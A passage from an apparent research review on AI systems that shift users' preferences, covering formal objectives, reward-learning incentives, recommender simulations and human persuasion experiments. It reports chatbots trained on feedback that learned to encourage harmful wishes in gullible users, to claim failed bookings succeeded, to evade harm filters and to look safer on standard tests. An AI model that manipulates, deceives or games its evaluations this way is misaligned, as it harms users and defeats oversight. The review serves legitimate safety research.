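Bob's case suggests that influence becomes more attractive as a system plans further ahead, and Carroll and colleagues' main theorem makes this precise for a simple class of problems. The person has two possible cognitive states, nothing happens by chance, and the change from the first state to the second is permanent. The system scores each step by the person's judgement at the time. If the system can earn a higher average score per step after changing the person than it ever could without changing them, every optimal policy will change the person when the planning horizon is long enough.

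The reason is that the cost of the change arises once and the benefit recurs. If it takes 1,000 points to win someone over and each step afterwards is worth one point more, influence pays as soon as more than 1,000 steps remain. (Bob falls just outside the theorem because he can change back, but the arithmetic is the same.)

Shortening the horizon can limit persuasion, but it also leaves later harm out of account. A system trained over ten steps cannot learn a form of persuasion that takes twenty, and it has less time to make up any reward lost while persuading people. But a recommender that looks one step ahead will choose clickbait, which gets more engagement now but leaves readers disillusioned and harder to please afterwards. With a longer horizon, the best policy is to show proper news until the last step, then switch to clickbait because there is no later engagement to lose. According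 to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They add that lengthening the horizon could also reward a system for building addictive habits, a strategy that a short-sighted system would never discover.

All of these effects can occur in one problem. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, doing nothing earns 1 point per step. Influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on.

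| Horizon | What the system can gain from influence |
|---|---|
| 1 step | Nothing, because the person cannot change in time |
| 2 to 5 steps | Influence is possible but costs more than it earns |
| 6 to 15 steps | Influence is the best policy |
| 16 steps or more | Influence is no longer worth it |

A developer who cut the horizon from 20 steps to 10 as a precaution would create the very incentive they feared.

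It can also be hard to tell what a system's horizon is. A video recommender may choose one video at a time, picking whichever it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session. But session length also depends on later recommendations. Carroll and colleagues show that if the company keeps retraining the predictor on the results, and the predictions are good enough, the system will approach the best long-term policy. By the same reasoning, a company that trained a chatbot on whether users come back next month could give it a horizon of about a month, even if the chatbot chose each reply separately.

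### Eight ways to score a changing person

No horizon is safe in general, so Carroll and colleagues ask whose judgement should be used to score each step. Let $R_\theta(t)$ be the score that the person in cognitive state $\theta$ gives to step $t$. The table shows what each of their eight objectives recommends for Bob, for Derek, and for a reader who might be offered clickbait. Bob starts with his original views and has at least three steps ahead of him.

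| Objective | What the system maximises | Bob | Derek | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(t)$ | Convert | Leave alone | News, then clickbait at the last step |
| Final reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_H}(t)$ | Convert | Encourage until the last step | News |
| Initial reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(t)$ | Leave alone | Encourage | Clickbait |
| Natural shifts reward | $\sum_t\sum_\theta P(\theta_t=\theta\mid\text{do nothing})\,R_\theta(t)$ | Leave alone | Encourage | Clickbait |
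| Constrained real-time reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(t)$, with no influence allowed | Leave alone | Leave alone | News |
| Myopic reward | $R_{\theta_t}(t)$, one step at a time | Leave alone | Encourage | Clickbait |
| Privileged reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta^*}(t)$ for one chosen state $\theta^*$ | Depends on $\theta^*$ | Depends on $\theta^*$ | Depends on $\theta^*$ |
| Pareto-efficient unambiguous desirability | No total; every $\theta$ must rate the policy at least as high as doing nothing | Leave alone | Leave alone | News |

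The argument for real-time reward is that the person living through a moment is the right one to judge it. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come close to this objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that point. The danger, as in Bob's case, is that the system can raise its score by turning a critical user into an enthusiastic one.

Final reward counts only the person's last judgement, which may seem the wisest because people often understand an experience better once it is over. But this ignores the judgements of every earlier self, and the system can do whatever makes the person approve at the end. Even with a single step, it is best to convert Bob, who will then give that step 100 rather than 10. Derek's assistant has him write poetry until the last step and then lets him stop, so that it is the ambitious Derek who looks back and approves.

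RLHF resembles this objective if each word or word fragment the model generates counts as a step, because raters judge an answer in the frame of mind it has left them in. Carroll and colleagues suggest this helps explain why models learn to flatter raters or hide information from them. The comparison is loose, as they acknowledge, because it treats reading one answer as a small change of preferences and assumes that the rater returns to the same starting point before the next.

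A developer uses something like initial reward when they first learn what a user wants and then train a chatbot over long simulated conversations. Suppose a therapy chatbot's user, Charlie, endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought when the developer records his preferences. The chatbot will encourage those patterns, even if he would have come to question them on his own.

Natural shifts reward is meant to fix this by scoring each step by the preferences the person would have had by then without the system. If Charlie would have changed his mind anyway, the chatbot follows his new preferences. But it gets no reward for helping him reach a view he would never have reached alone, which is the purpose of a therapy chatbot. The objective also doesn't prevent influence. Derek would have kept dreaming of poetry if left alone, so his assistant still pushes him into it.

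Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, constrained real-time reward, directly rules out influence. The system may satisfy people's current preferences only in ways that leave their development exactly as it would have been without the system. In most of their examples, only doing nothing meets this condition. An AI tutor would have great difficulty following this rule, because a pupil's cognitive state includes beliefs and so changes when the pupil learns something.

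Most deployed recommenders use something close to myopic reward, choosing the item that the user is most likely to engage with now. Standard RLHF does too if a step is a whole reply rather than a single word, so which objective it matches depends on how one defines a step. A system that ignores the future cannot plan to change people, but it will still serve clickbait, and it also cannot plan in useful ways.

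Privileged reward evaluates everything by the preferences a person has in one chosen cognitive state. Research that tries to correct for people's known biases takes this form, as does Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should pursue what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. The objective works if the chosen state is the right one, but all the difficulty then lies in choosing it. Even in a well-chosen state, a person may approve of actions that take them further from the outlook they have in that state, as ambitious Derek does. Carroll and colleagues also point out that an ordinary reward model, fitted to many raters in many states of mind, may amount to a privileged reward that matches nobody's preferences.

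The last objective in the table allows some influence. A policy $\pi$ is unambiguously desirable if every cognitive state the person could reach rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

$$EU_\theta(\pi)\;\ge\;EU_\theta(\text{do nothing})\quad\text{for all }\theta$$

$EU_\theta$ is the expected total score according to $\theta$. Among the policies that pass, the system must use a Pareto-efficient one, meaning that it cannot be improved for one state without making it worse for another. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the rule with Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Undecided Taylor, Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher all prefer either career to staying stuck, so the assistant may encourage either one.

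Real disagreements are rarely this easy to resolve. In Bob's case, the rule permits only doing nothing. The rule also gives a veto to every version of the person that any policy could produce, including policies the system would never use. If an assistant were persuasive enough to turn Alice against all dietary advice, that possible version of Alice could veto such advice today. The rule would therefore tend to permit less as systems became more persuasive.

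Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks causing undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. They support this with a few small, hand-built examples. One example is enough to show that an objective can fail, but it gives no evidence of how often real systems do.

### Steering the answer while learning it

In these examples, the system knows all of the person's reward functions from the start. A real assistant has to learn what someone wants while acting, so it may be able to influence the answer. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem using the example of a child who asks a parent what career to pursue.

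Suppose a child will adopt whatever career goal the first parent they ask suggests. Being a banker is worth 10 points if banking is the goal, and being a doctor is worth 1 point if medicine is. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", they will score highest by asking the mother. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable, because the learner's actions change which goal it should expect to end up with. Suppose also that asking the mother loses the child a point whichever goal they adopt. The child still asks her and gets 9 points instead of 1, even though, for either goal held fixed, asking her scores a point less than asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its goals would lead to this kind of loss.

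The opposite problem is a system that avoids asking. In one simulation, the learner correctly predicted that both parents would say "doctor". But as long as it asked neither of them, it was treated as half uncertain about the goal, so it collected the banker's money, for an expected 4.9 points by its own scoring. By the correct goal, it earned −0.1. An assistant with this incentive would avoid raising the subject of food whenever it expected Alice to answer "vegetables". Asking people what they want and why can help tell noise from lasting change, but it is reliable only if the system gains nothing from when and how it asks.

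A learning process is unriggable if the learner's actions cannot change the goal it will learn on average. The learner can still exploit such a process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program normally earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, the program can choose to earn the point if its opponent wins instead. White and black are still equally likely to be the colour that must win, so the average is the same, but the program can now earn its point by losing on purpose.

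Armstrong and colleagues therefore want learning to be uninfluenceable, meaning that the goal depends only on facts that the learner's actions cannot change. A counterfactual can give any learning process this property. If someone tells a system to maximise the reward written on a note in an envelope an hour from now, the system can write the note itself. If the instruction instead refers to what would have been in the envelope if nobody had switched the system on, forging the note is useless. In the simulation where the ordinary learner earned −0.1, a learner with a counterfactual goal earned 0.9.

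Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that this safety requires designers to settle a great deal beforehand, because a process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. This is a problem when preferences keep changing. An assistant bound to what Alice would have said without it could adapt to her doctor's news, but it would have to disregard anything she decided because of facts the assistant told her.

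### Giving no credit for changing the person

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, keep the system's goal the same but change how it counts the effects of its actions. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what would be good there and easy to do harm on purpose, as with a person's political beliefs. The system may respond to the delicate part but should get no credit for results it achieves by changing that part.

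In the simplest example, a robot has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing in the short way, beside a river. An ordinary learner pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. Under a path-specific objective, the robot calculates its score as if the person would stay put whatever it did. Pushing the person then adds nothing to its score, so it takes the long way. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the robot uses the short way, so it still adapts to changes it did not plan.

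Alice's attitude to food is the delicate part. When the assistant considers reassuring her, it predicts her later ratings as if that attitude had developed under some default action, such as saying nothing. It therefore doesn't count the higher ratings a more relaxed Alice would give later as a reason to reassure her. But if reassurance also pleases Alice now, while she is worried, the assistant may choose it for that reason, and she will still relax.

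Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method is safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it rarely do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people are already influenced in many directions. In their simulated recommender, however, users came to like whatever they saw, and their preferences drifted even when the system had no incentive to change them, though more slowly than when it did. Carroll and colleagues therefore define influence to include side effects.

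The calculation is also hard to carry out in practice. It needs a causal model of how actions affect the person, and Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments cannot establish these effects over more than one step without further assumptions. Someone also has to observe the person's state of mind and decide which parts of it are delicate, a decision they call ethically complicated.

### The meaning of doing nothing

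Most of these proposals compare the system with a default. Natural shifts reward, constrained reward and unambiguous desirability all need one, and so does the definition of influence. A news feed has to show something, so it has no obvious default. Carroll and colleagues list defaults that researchers have used, including chronological posts, random recommendations, a different recommender and no platform at all. For Alice's assistant, the default could be no assistant at all, or one that answers her questions without ever bringing up food.

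Changing which action counts as doing nothing can change whether a system counts as influencing people. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing news as doing nothing, and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. If clickbait were the default, readers would naturally become disillusioned, and a system that showed them news would be influencing them. Under the constrained objective, the system would then have to disillusion them.

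Kanwal and Tran let the default depend on the setting. For many systems it might be minimal intervention, while for an educational one it could be what a human tutor would have done. They also replace the ban on influence with limits on how far a system may move someone's preferences in a single step and over a whole period. Each limit covers a weakness in the other, since a limit of half a point a day would still permit 15 points in a month, and a monthly limit alone would permit the whole change in one evening. Someone still has to choose the limits and a way to measure the distance between two sets of preferences.

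### Do the results depend on the chosen numbers?

Bob's scores are invented, and different ones could give a different answer. Data on his choices would not settle which scores are right. Suppose a developer fits one Bradley–Terry model to the original Bob's choices and another to the conspiracy theorist's. Since choices depend only on differences between scores, the developer can learn that the second Bob prefers the content by 200 points, but not whether his two scores are 100 and −100 or 0 and −200. With the first pair, converting him gives a higher total score if the interaction lasts at least three steps. With the second, it never does, because the system loses 100 points at the start and gains nothing afterwards.

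In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a person gives doing nothing 5 points and influence 0. Once influenced, the same person gives doing nothing 25 points and influence 20. Both versions prefer to be left alone, by the same margin, so there is no normative ambiguity. But if each step is scored by the person's preferences at that step, doing nothing for ten steps earns 50 points, while influencing the person at every step but the last earns 185. The system therefore influences the person against the wishes of both versions, because the influenced version scores both actions higher. Subtracting 20 from both of the influenced person's scores removes this incentive without changing any preference.

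Only real-time and final reward have this flaw, because they let a policy choose which version of the person does the scoring. The other six objectives either fix the judge in advance or compare options within one judge's scores, so adding the same amount to all of that judge's scores doesn't change the result. Pairwise choices don't show how high a person's scores are overall, so a developer who has only those choices cannot know whether a real-time objective gives the system a reason to change people. Ratings on an absolute scale do show this, but only if a score of 80 means the same before and after the change. The rising standards of Chatbot Arena's voters are a reason to doubt that.

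Carroll and colleagues address a related complaint, that if Bob truly dreaded becoming a conspiracy theorist, his objection should have been strong enough to outweigh all the later enjoyment. They reply that the conspiracy-theorist Bob could then raise his scores too, and the two would keep raising them forever. They take this as evidence against adding up the scores of different selves. They also argue that people in those states of mind could plausibly give the scores used in the paper.

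A harder case uses the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energised, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. The two cases are mathematically identical, so each objective that Carroll and colleagues consider treats Diana and Bob alike if the same version of the person is the judge in both cases. Many people would still want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other system to leave Bob alone. Justifying this difference requires facts that the model leaves out, such as whether the person was deceived.

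Bob and Diana might supply some of those facts themselves. Diana may wish she were the sort of person who exercises, and Alice's first instruction was to overrule her own later wishes. Carroll and colleagues use reward functions that score what the system does and what happens in the world, but do not directly score changes from one state of mind to another. They list this as a limitation and suggest that letting people score such changes could better capture legitimacy and autonomy.

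### Retraining and whole populations

Later models do not assume one user and one fixed system. Tomašev and colleagues present their model of a population as going beyond Carroll and colleagues' analysis of a single person. They vary how strongly assistants align with their users and study how this interacts with a changing environment, who is connected to whom, and how much people differ. An assistant in this model gains nothing from influencing its user but still does so by acting on an outdated picture of them.

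*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) includes retraining in its mathematical model. In each round, users choose among a model's outputs according to a generalised Bradley–Terry rule, and the platform trains the next model on the outputs they chose, either alone or combined with a fixed set of real data. The users' preferences then move towards the features of the new model's outputs. Alice's taste for reassurance could spread to other users through this feedback loop.

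The loop can form without anyone planning ahead, so a shorter planning horizon would not prevent it. The fixed data can slow the loop, but because they are old judgements, they also make the model slower to follow changes that have other causes.

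## Simulations and training experiments on learned influence

Even if the best policy in a formal model is to change people's preferences, a training method may never find it. Researchers can test this by training a system on simulated users and measuring how much those users' preferences change. Such an experiment can show that the incentive is strong enough for a system to learn from, but not how much real people would change, because the researchers write the rule for how simulated users respond.

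### Recommenders that change their users

A recommender can predict clicks more accurately by modeling its users better or by making them more predictable. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies the second possibility, focusing on systems that optimize only for the current step. Such systems should have no incentive to change people, because the benefit comes later.

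Krueger and colleagues' simplest test is a game in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses half a point now and earns a full point in the next round, so a learner that counts only the current round should never cooperate. A basic learner behaved this way. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that happened to cooperate were still collecting points from their earlier moves, so the procedure copied them and cooperation spread, although no learner planned ahead. A company that tries many versions of a recommender and keeps the ones with the best monthly figures selects in a similar way.

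The same effect appeared in a simulated news feed. Each article raised a reader's interest in its subject, and readers who disliked what they saw visited less often. With selection among 20 recommenders, accuracy improved faster, but readers' interests and the makeup of the audience also drifted faster. The simulation's rules guaranteed some drift in every version, so the experiment shows only that selection increased it. Selection had this effect on recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, but it reduced the drift caused by weaker ones. One remedy was to move each learner to a different copy of its environment at every step, so that another learner received the benefit of its influence. This removed most of the problem in the game but did not work well in the news feed.

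Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trained a recommender that takes later clicks into account. It made 30 recommendations to each of five kinds of simulated user, choosing among left-wing, centrist and right-wing articles. A strongly left-wing user clicked on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Under a rule loosely based on research into polarisation, showing users an article from the opposing side made them more likely to click on their own side's articles later.

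The recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session inferring each user's political side. In the second quarter it mostly showed articles from the opposite side, which few users clicked, and in the second half it showed users, who were now more partisan, the articles they preferred. Suppose one right-wing article raises a left-wing user's click rate on left-wing articles from 40% to 44%. Showing it loses 0.3 expected clicks at that step but gains 0.04 at every later step, so it increases total expected clicks if at least eight steps remain. Centrists did not respond to opposing articles in this way, and the recommender showed them what they already liked.

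A crude alternative that recommended at random for ten steps and then stuck with the source that had the best record earned about as much. The comparison slightly favours this alternative, since ten random recommendations also polarise people a little. Training still arrived at the polarising strategy every time Kasirzadeh and Evans repeated it. They also argue that the counterfactual goals proposed by Armstrong and colleagues would not help here. Those goals require that a user's hidden interests have no effect on what the system observes, but a recommender relies on clicks because they reveal those interests.

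### Estimating and penalising the change

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to predict a recommender's influence on users before deployment. Each simulated user has a favourite direction on a circle of possible content and usually picks items close to it. Users' preferences gradually shift towards ones that the feed makes easy to satisfy, though users still give weight to what they like now. In some parts of the circle users choose less randomly, so a recommender can gain engagement by shifting their preferences there.

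The researchers trained a neural network on 7,500 short histories of what users saw and chose. Given a formula for how preferences lead to choices, the network inferred how the preferences themselves were moving, and it could then simulate people's response to a new recommender. To discourage unwanted changes, Carroll and colleagues scored each chosen item three times:

$$r(u_t) + r(u_0) + r(u_t^{\text{random}})$$

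$u_t$ is the user's current preferences, $u_0$ is their initial ones, and $u_t^{\text{random}}$ is those they would have developed by then if the feed had been random. The sum combines three of the eight objectives from the formal analysis (real-time, initial and natural shifts reward), treating random recommendations as equivalent to doing nothing. The table gives the total scores when the system trained directly on the simulated users.

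| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under a random feed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One step ahead, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty got the most engagement, but from users whose original preferences would have given those items a score of about zero. The penalty kept users' preferences much closer to their original ones and to those they would have developed with a random feed. It also reduced engagement by about 30%, which the paper describes as slight, though a company might disagree. The sum in the last column is weak evidence of success because the penalised system was trained to maximise that same sum.

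A real company would have to train on the network's simulated users instead. When the researchers did this, the penalised system still did far better with the true users, with a sum of 15.52 against 3.36 for the unpenalised system. The network ranked the two systems correctly, but it estimated the unpenalised system's sum at 7.17, more than double the true figure, and so badly underestimated the harm. The researchers had also designed the environment so that manipulation would be rewarded, which may or may not be true of real feeds.

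### Chatbots trained on user feedback

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the question in language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with safety training, and had other language models play its users and rate its replies. In each round, training reinforced the best-rated conversations and discouraged the worst-rated ones.

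| Setting | What simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as drug use | To encourage the wish |
| Booking help | Hearing nothing about a failed booking | To claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky first step | Going ahead and enjoying it | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

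These habits appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy setting, the researchers then made most users "non-gameable", meaning they did not reward harmful encouragement. Background notes that the chatbot could read described the rest as gullible or overdependent on it. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Williams and colleagues report that the result does not depend on telling the chatbot outright who is gullible.

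Most of this exploits preferences that people already had. A therapy conversation lasts a single exchange, and the user who wants drugs wanted them before it began. The advice setting comes closer to induced preference change, because its users start out undecided and the chatbot greatly increased the share who went ahead. However, the researchers concede that the feedback in that setting is unrealistic. They also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly. So nobody in these experiments trained a chatbot to change a user's outlook over six months, as Alice's assistant did.

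Two safeguards gave disappointing results. Mixing in ordinary safety data barely reduced harm in the therapy setting, even when it made up three quarters of the training data, but it improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests, which made a harmful model look safer. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped inventing bookings and instead learned to discourage users from booking at all, which is harder to detect. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the openly harmful examples, but the chatbot still learned harmful habits from the borderline ones that remained.

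Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed no change after training, and never did when 2% of users were susceptible. A test that averages over all users will easily miss behaviour aimed at 2% of them. Developers would do better to examine conversations with particular kinds of user, including those who give unusually high ratings.

### Do other models learn the same habits?

Williams and colleagues got similar results with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) reused three of the settings on eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half the simulated users were susceptible, and the researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated these users than the rest.

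Larger models were less exploitative in the therapy setting (the rank correlation with size was −0.84) but more exploitative when giving advice (0.81) and discussing politics (0.72). In the therapy setting, the larger models found harmless ways to earn high ratings. Eshuijs and colleagues attribute the reversal to features such as the chatbot's assigned role and whether it must infer a user's susceptibility from their writing. Most safety tests taken before training did not predict which models would become exploitative. A flattery test was predictive in the advice setting, where the models that flattered least before training also exploited people least.

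The newer study's training method may have made harm harder to learn. It compares five answers to the same prompt, so training can only reinforce behaviour the model already produces fairly often. Williams and colleagues picked the conversations with the most extreme ratings out of 160, so a rare piece of bad advice could enter the training data if it was rated well. The newer study therefore repeats the basic result under different training, but its models mostly date from 2023 and 2024, so it provides little evidence about today's much more capable ones.

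In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B and the somewhat newer Qwen3-8B to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users, with instructions to stay truthful. Deceptive or otherwise harmful content became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons. Under one training method, disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, and its posts beat the untrained model's about 57.5% of the time. But deception was only loosely linked to success. Under another method, Qwen's sales pitches misrepresented products more often and won almost no extra customers. The Llama model's social media posts contained less disinformation after training.

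This study also included a small test with real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). Descriptions that appeal to simulated customers can evidently appeal to real ones, but choosing a description once doesn't show that anyone's preferences changed.

Companies use real reactions in training. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model built from "Love" reactions to Meta's chatbot, combined with separate models for helpfulness and safety. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), on another commercial chatbot, reports that models of users' thumbs-up were unsuitable as a direct training target. People tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, among the thanks and good wishes, so the reward model learned to favour flattery. A similar problem led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o. The CharacterFlywheel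 developers still used the thumbs-up signal to rank candidate answers, where it has less influence on what the chatbot learns.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Repeated training on a whole population raises a different question, which is where the process ends. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. They write $D(\theta)$ for the data that appear after someone deploys a model with parameters $\theta$. The model's performative risk is its average error on those data:

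$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

where $\ell$ is the error on one case $Z$. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data it has produced, so retraining leaves it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if its risk is the lowest possible once each model's effect on the data counts.

Here is their coin-tossing example recast as a news feed. Without the feed's influence, 70% of readers would like a certain kind of article. The feed gives articles more prominence when it predicts that more readers will like them, and this prominence makes more readers like them. For every ten percentage points by which the prediction exceeds 50%, another 2.5% of readers like the articles.

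| | Feed predicts | Readers who like it | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stable** | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| **Optimal** | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

If the company starts from a prediction of 50% and keeps retraining, its predictions rise to 70%, 75% and 76.25%, and eventually settle at 76.7%. By then 6.7% of readers have changed their minds, although nobody tried to influence them. The predictions are now exactly right, so checking them against the data would not reveal the influence. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows more generally that a predictor can shape outcomes and still look accurate.

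The optimal model overstates readers' interest by ten points and still has a lower error, because it makes readers more alike and so easier to predict. "Optimal" refers only to the model's own score. A company that moved from plain retraining to minimising performative risk would be rewarding its system for changing people. The gain from switching can be large, since *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that stable models can be arbitrarily worse than optimal ones. A review, *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), points out that firms with enough power to change people in this way can steer populations towards whatever is more profitable.

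Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the error function is well behaved and people do not respond too strongly to small changes in the model. They also assume that deploying the same model twice produces the same data. This excludes lasting preference change, since people whose preferences changed during the first deployment could produce different data during the second.

### A population with personal assistants

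The population model by Tomašev and colleagues lets people change permanently. It simulates 1,000 people, each with an assistant, and represents each person's values as 60 numbers. The set of values that best suits current conditions shifts as those conditions change. People move towards this set by learning, while their assistants pull them back towards their past values.

If conditions change at a steady speed $v$, a person ends up behind the target by a distance of

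$$\frac{\alpha+\lambda}{\lambda\, w}\,v$$

Here $\alpha$ is the strength of the assistant's pull, $\lambda$ is how quickly it updates its picture of the user, and $w$ is how quickly the person learns from circumstances. With the model's default $w$ of 0.05, the delay works out as follows:

| Assistant's pull ($\alpha$) | Assistant's updating speed ($\lambda$) | How far the person lags behind |
|---|---|---|
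| None | Any | 20 steps |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 steps |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 100 steps |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 40 steps |

A given delay does more harm when conditions change faster, and even strong anchoring does no harm when conditions don't change. After a sudden large change, simulated people recovered quickly if their assistants anchored them weakly, but remained stuck if the anchoring was strong.

People in the model stop using an assistant when it no longer matches their values. But the gap between a person's values and the assistant's picture of them depends only on $v$ and $\lambda$, because a strong pull holds back both. With the default settings, people would keep using their assistants more than 99% of the time, however far they and their assistants had fallen behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

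The slowdown can also spread to society if institutions adapt to what people value. When institutions adapt as fast as individuals learn, conditions change at half the speed that outside pressures alone would produce. Assistants with the default settings reduce this fraction from a half to a third.

Faster updating is an obvious remedy, though the researchers warn that it could make assistants swing back and forth. They also tested assistants that reduce their influence when a user's values no longer suit the conditions. This worked in the simulation, where the program has access to which values suit the conditions, but a real assistant would have to guess.

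The model assumes that assistants pull people towards the past, so its results show what effects such anchoring would have but are not evidence that it occurs. The model also assumes that people ought to adapt to every change in conditions. If a society were abandoning its protections for human rights, the model would count an assistant that kept its user attached to those protections as a failure. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that strong anchoring might be a safeguard in that case.

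## Experiments on opinions and moral judgements after talking with AI

In the simulations, researchers decided in advance how people would respond to an AI system. To find out how people really respond, researchers can randomly assign some participants to use the system and compare their answers with those of the other participants.

### Writing with a slanted assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant, built on the early OpenAI model GPT-3, that suggested the next words whenever they paused. It had hidden instructions to argue either for or against social media. In a survey straight afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good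 for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The critical assistant shifted opinions about as far in the other direction.

Haste explains only part of this, since participants wrote 63% of their sentences without help and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant. Few noticed the assistant's slant, and even among people who disagreed with it, only 30% called its suggestions unbalanced.

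The researchers did not ask for opinions before the task, in case people felt bound by their first answer. Instead, they asked participants at the end what they had thought beforehand, and the assistant had affected those recollections too, by 14% of a standard deviation. If Alice's assistant asks what she used to think about fast food, her memory may already reflect its influence. A record of her opinion from before she started using the assistant would be better evidence.

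*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes a larger follow-up by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues with 2,582 people. In the first of two experiments, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing. Those whose GPT-3.5 assistant favoured the tests ended up more in favour of the tests than those who wrote alone, by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Reading a list of the same arguments had a weaker effect. About 30% of those with the assistant accepted none of its suggestions, but their opinions also shifted. In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who wrote with a slanted GPT-4 assistant shifted from their earlier answers towards the position it favoured, while the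 control group did not.

Neither team checked whether the shift lasted. Williams-Ceci mentions several possible mechanisms, including that writing a one-sided essay makes that side's reasons easier to recall. Zaller and Feldman would expect this, and in their account the effect should fade as other reasons come to mind. Alternatively, people may infer their opinion from what they have just written, and an opinion formed that way might last longer.

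In the second experiment, the researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, but both groups shifted as much as people who were told nothing. Warnings have worked in other settings. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified images of tissue with an AI's advice and then without it, and those who had read a warning about errors picked up less of the AI's bias. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was worse at correcting people's economic misconceptions if they thought it was partisan. Perhaps people can discount a recommendation or an argument more easily than a sentence they have helped to write.

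### Chatbots that argue for a side

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) collected 76,977 responses from British adults. Participants discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a given position. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and left people about 9.4 points closer to that position, on a 100-point scale, than a control group that had no such conversation.

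The model was most persuasive when told to use facts and evidence. This moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point. But when told to use facts, one version of GPT-4o made claims that were accurate only 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims themselves didn't seem to help, since a model told to invent information was no more persuasive than one simply told to use facts.

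Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. Using it to choose the best of at least 12 candidate replies raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9. Williams, Carroll and colleagues had used simulated users to show that a chatbot can learn from people's reactions. Hackenburg and colleagues used real people's reactions, although they rewarded persuasion deliberately.

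*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports similar experiments run before three national elections. Participants rated their preference between two candidates on a scale from 0 to 100, then talked with a chatbot that supported one of the candidates. The table shows the gap between the groups whose chatbots supported different candidates.

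| Election | Participants | Gap in points | Gap when chatbots avoided facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 | Not tested |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 | 4.2 |
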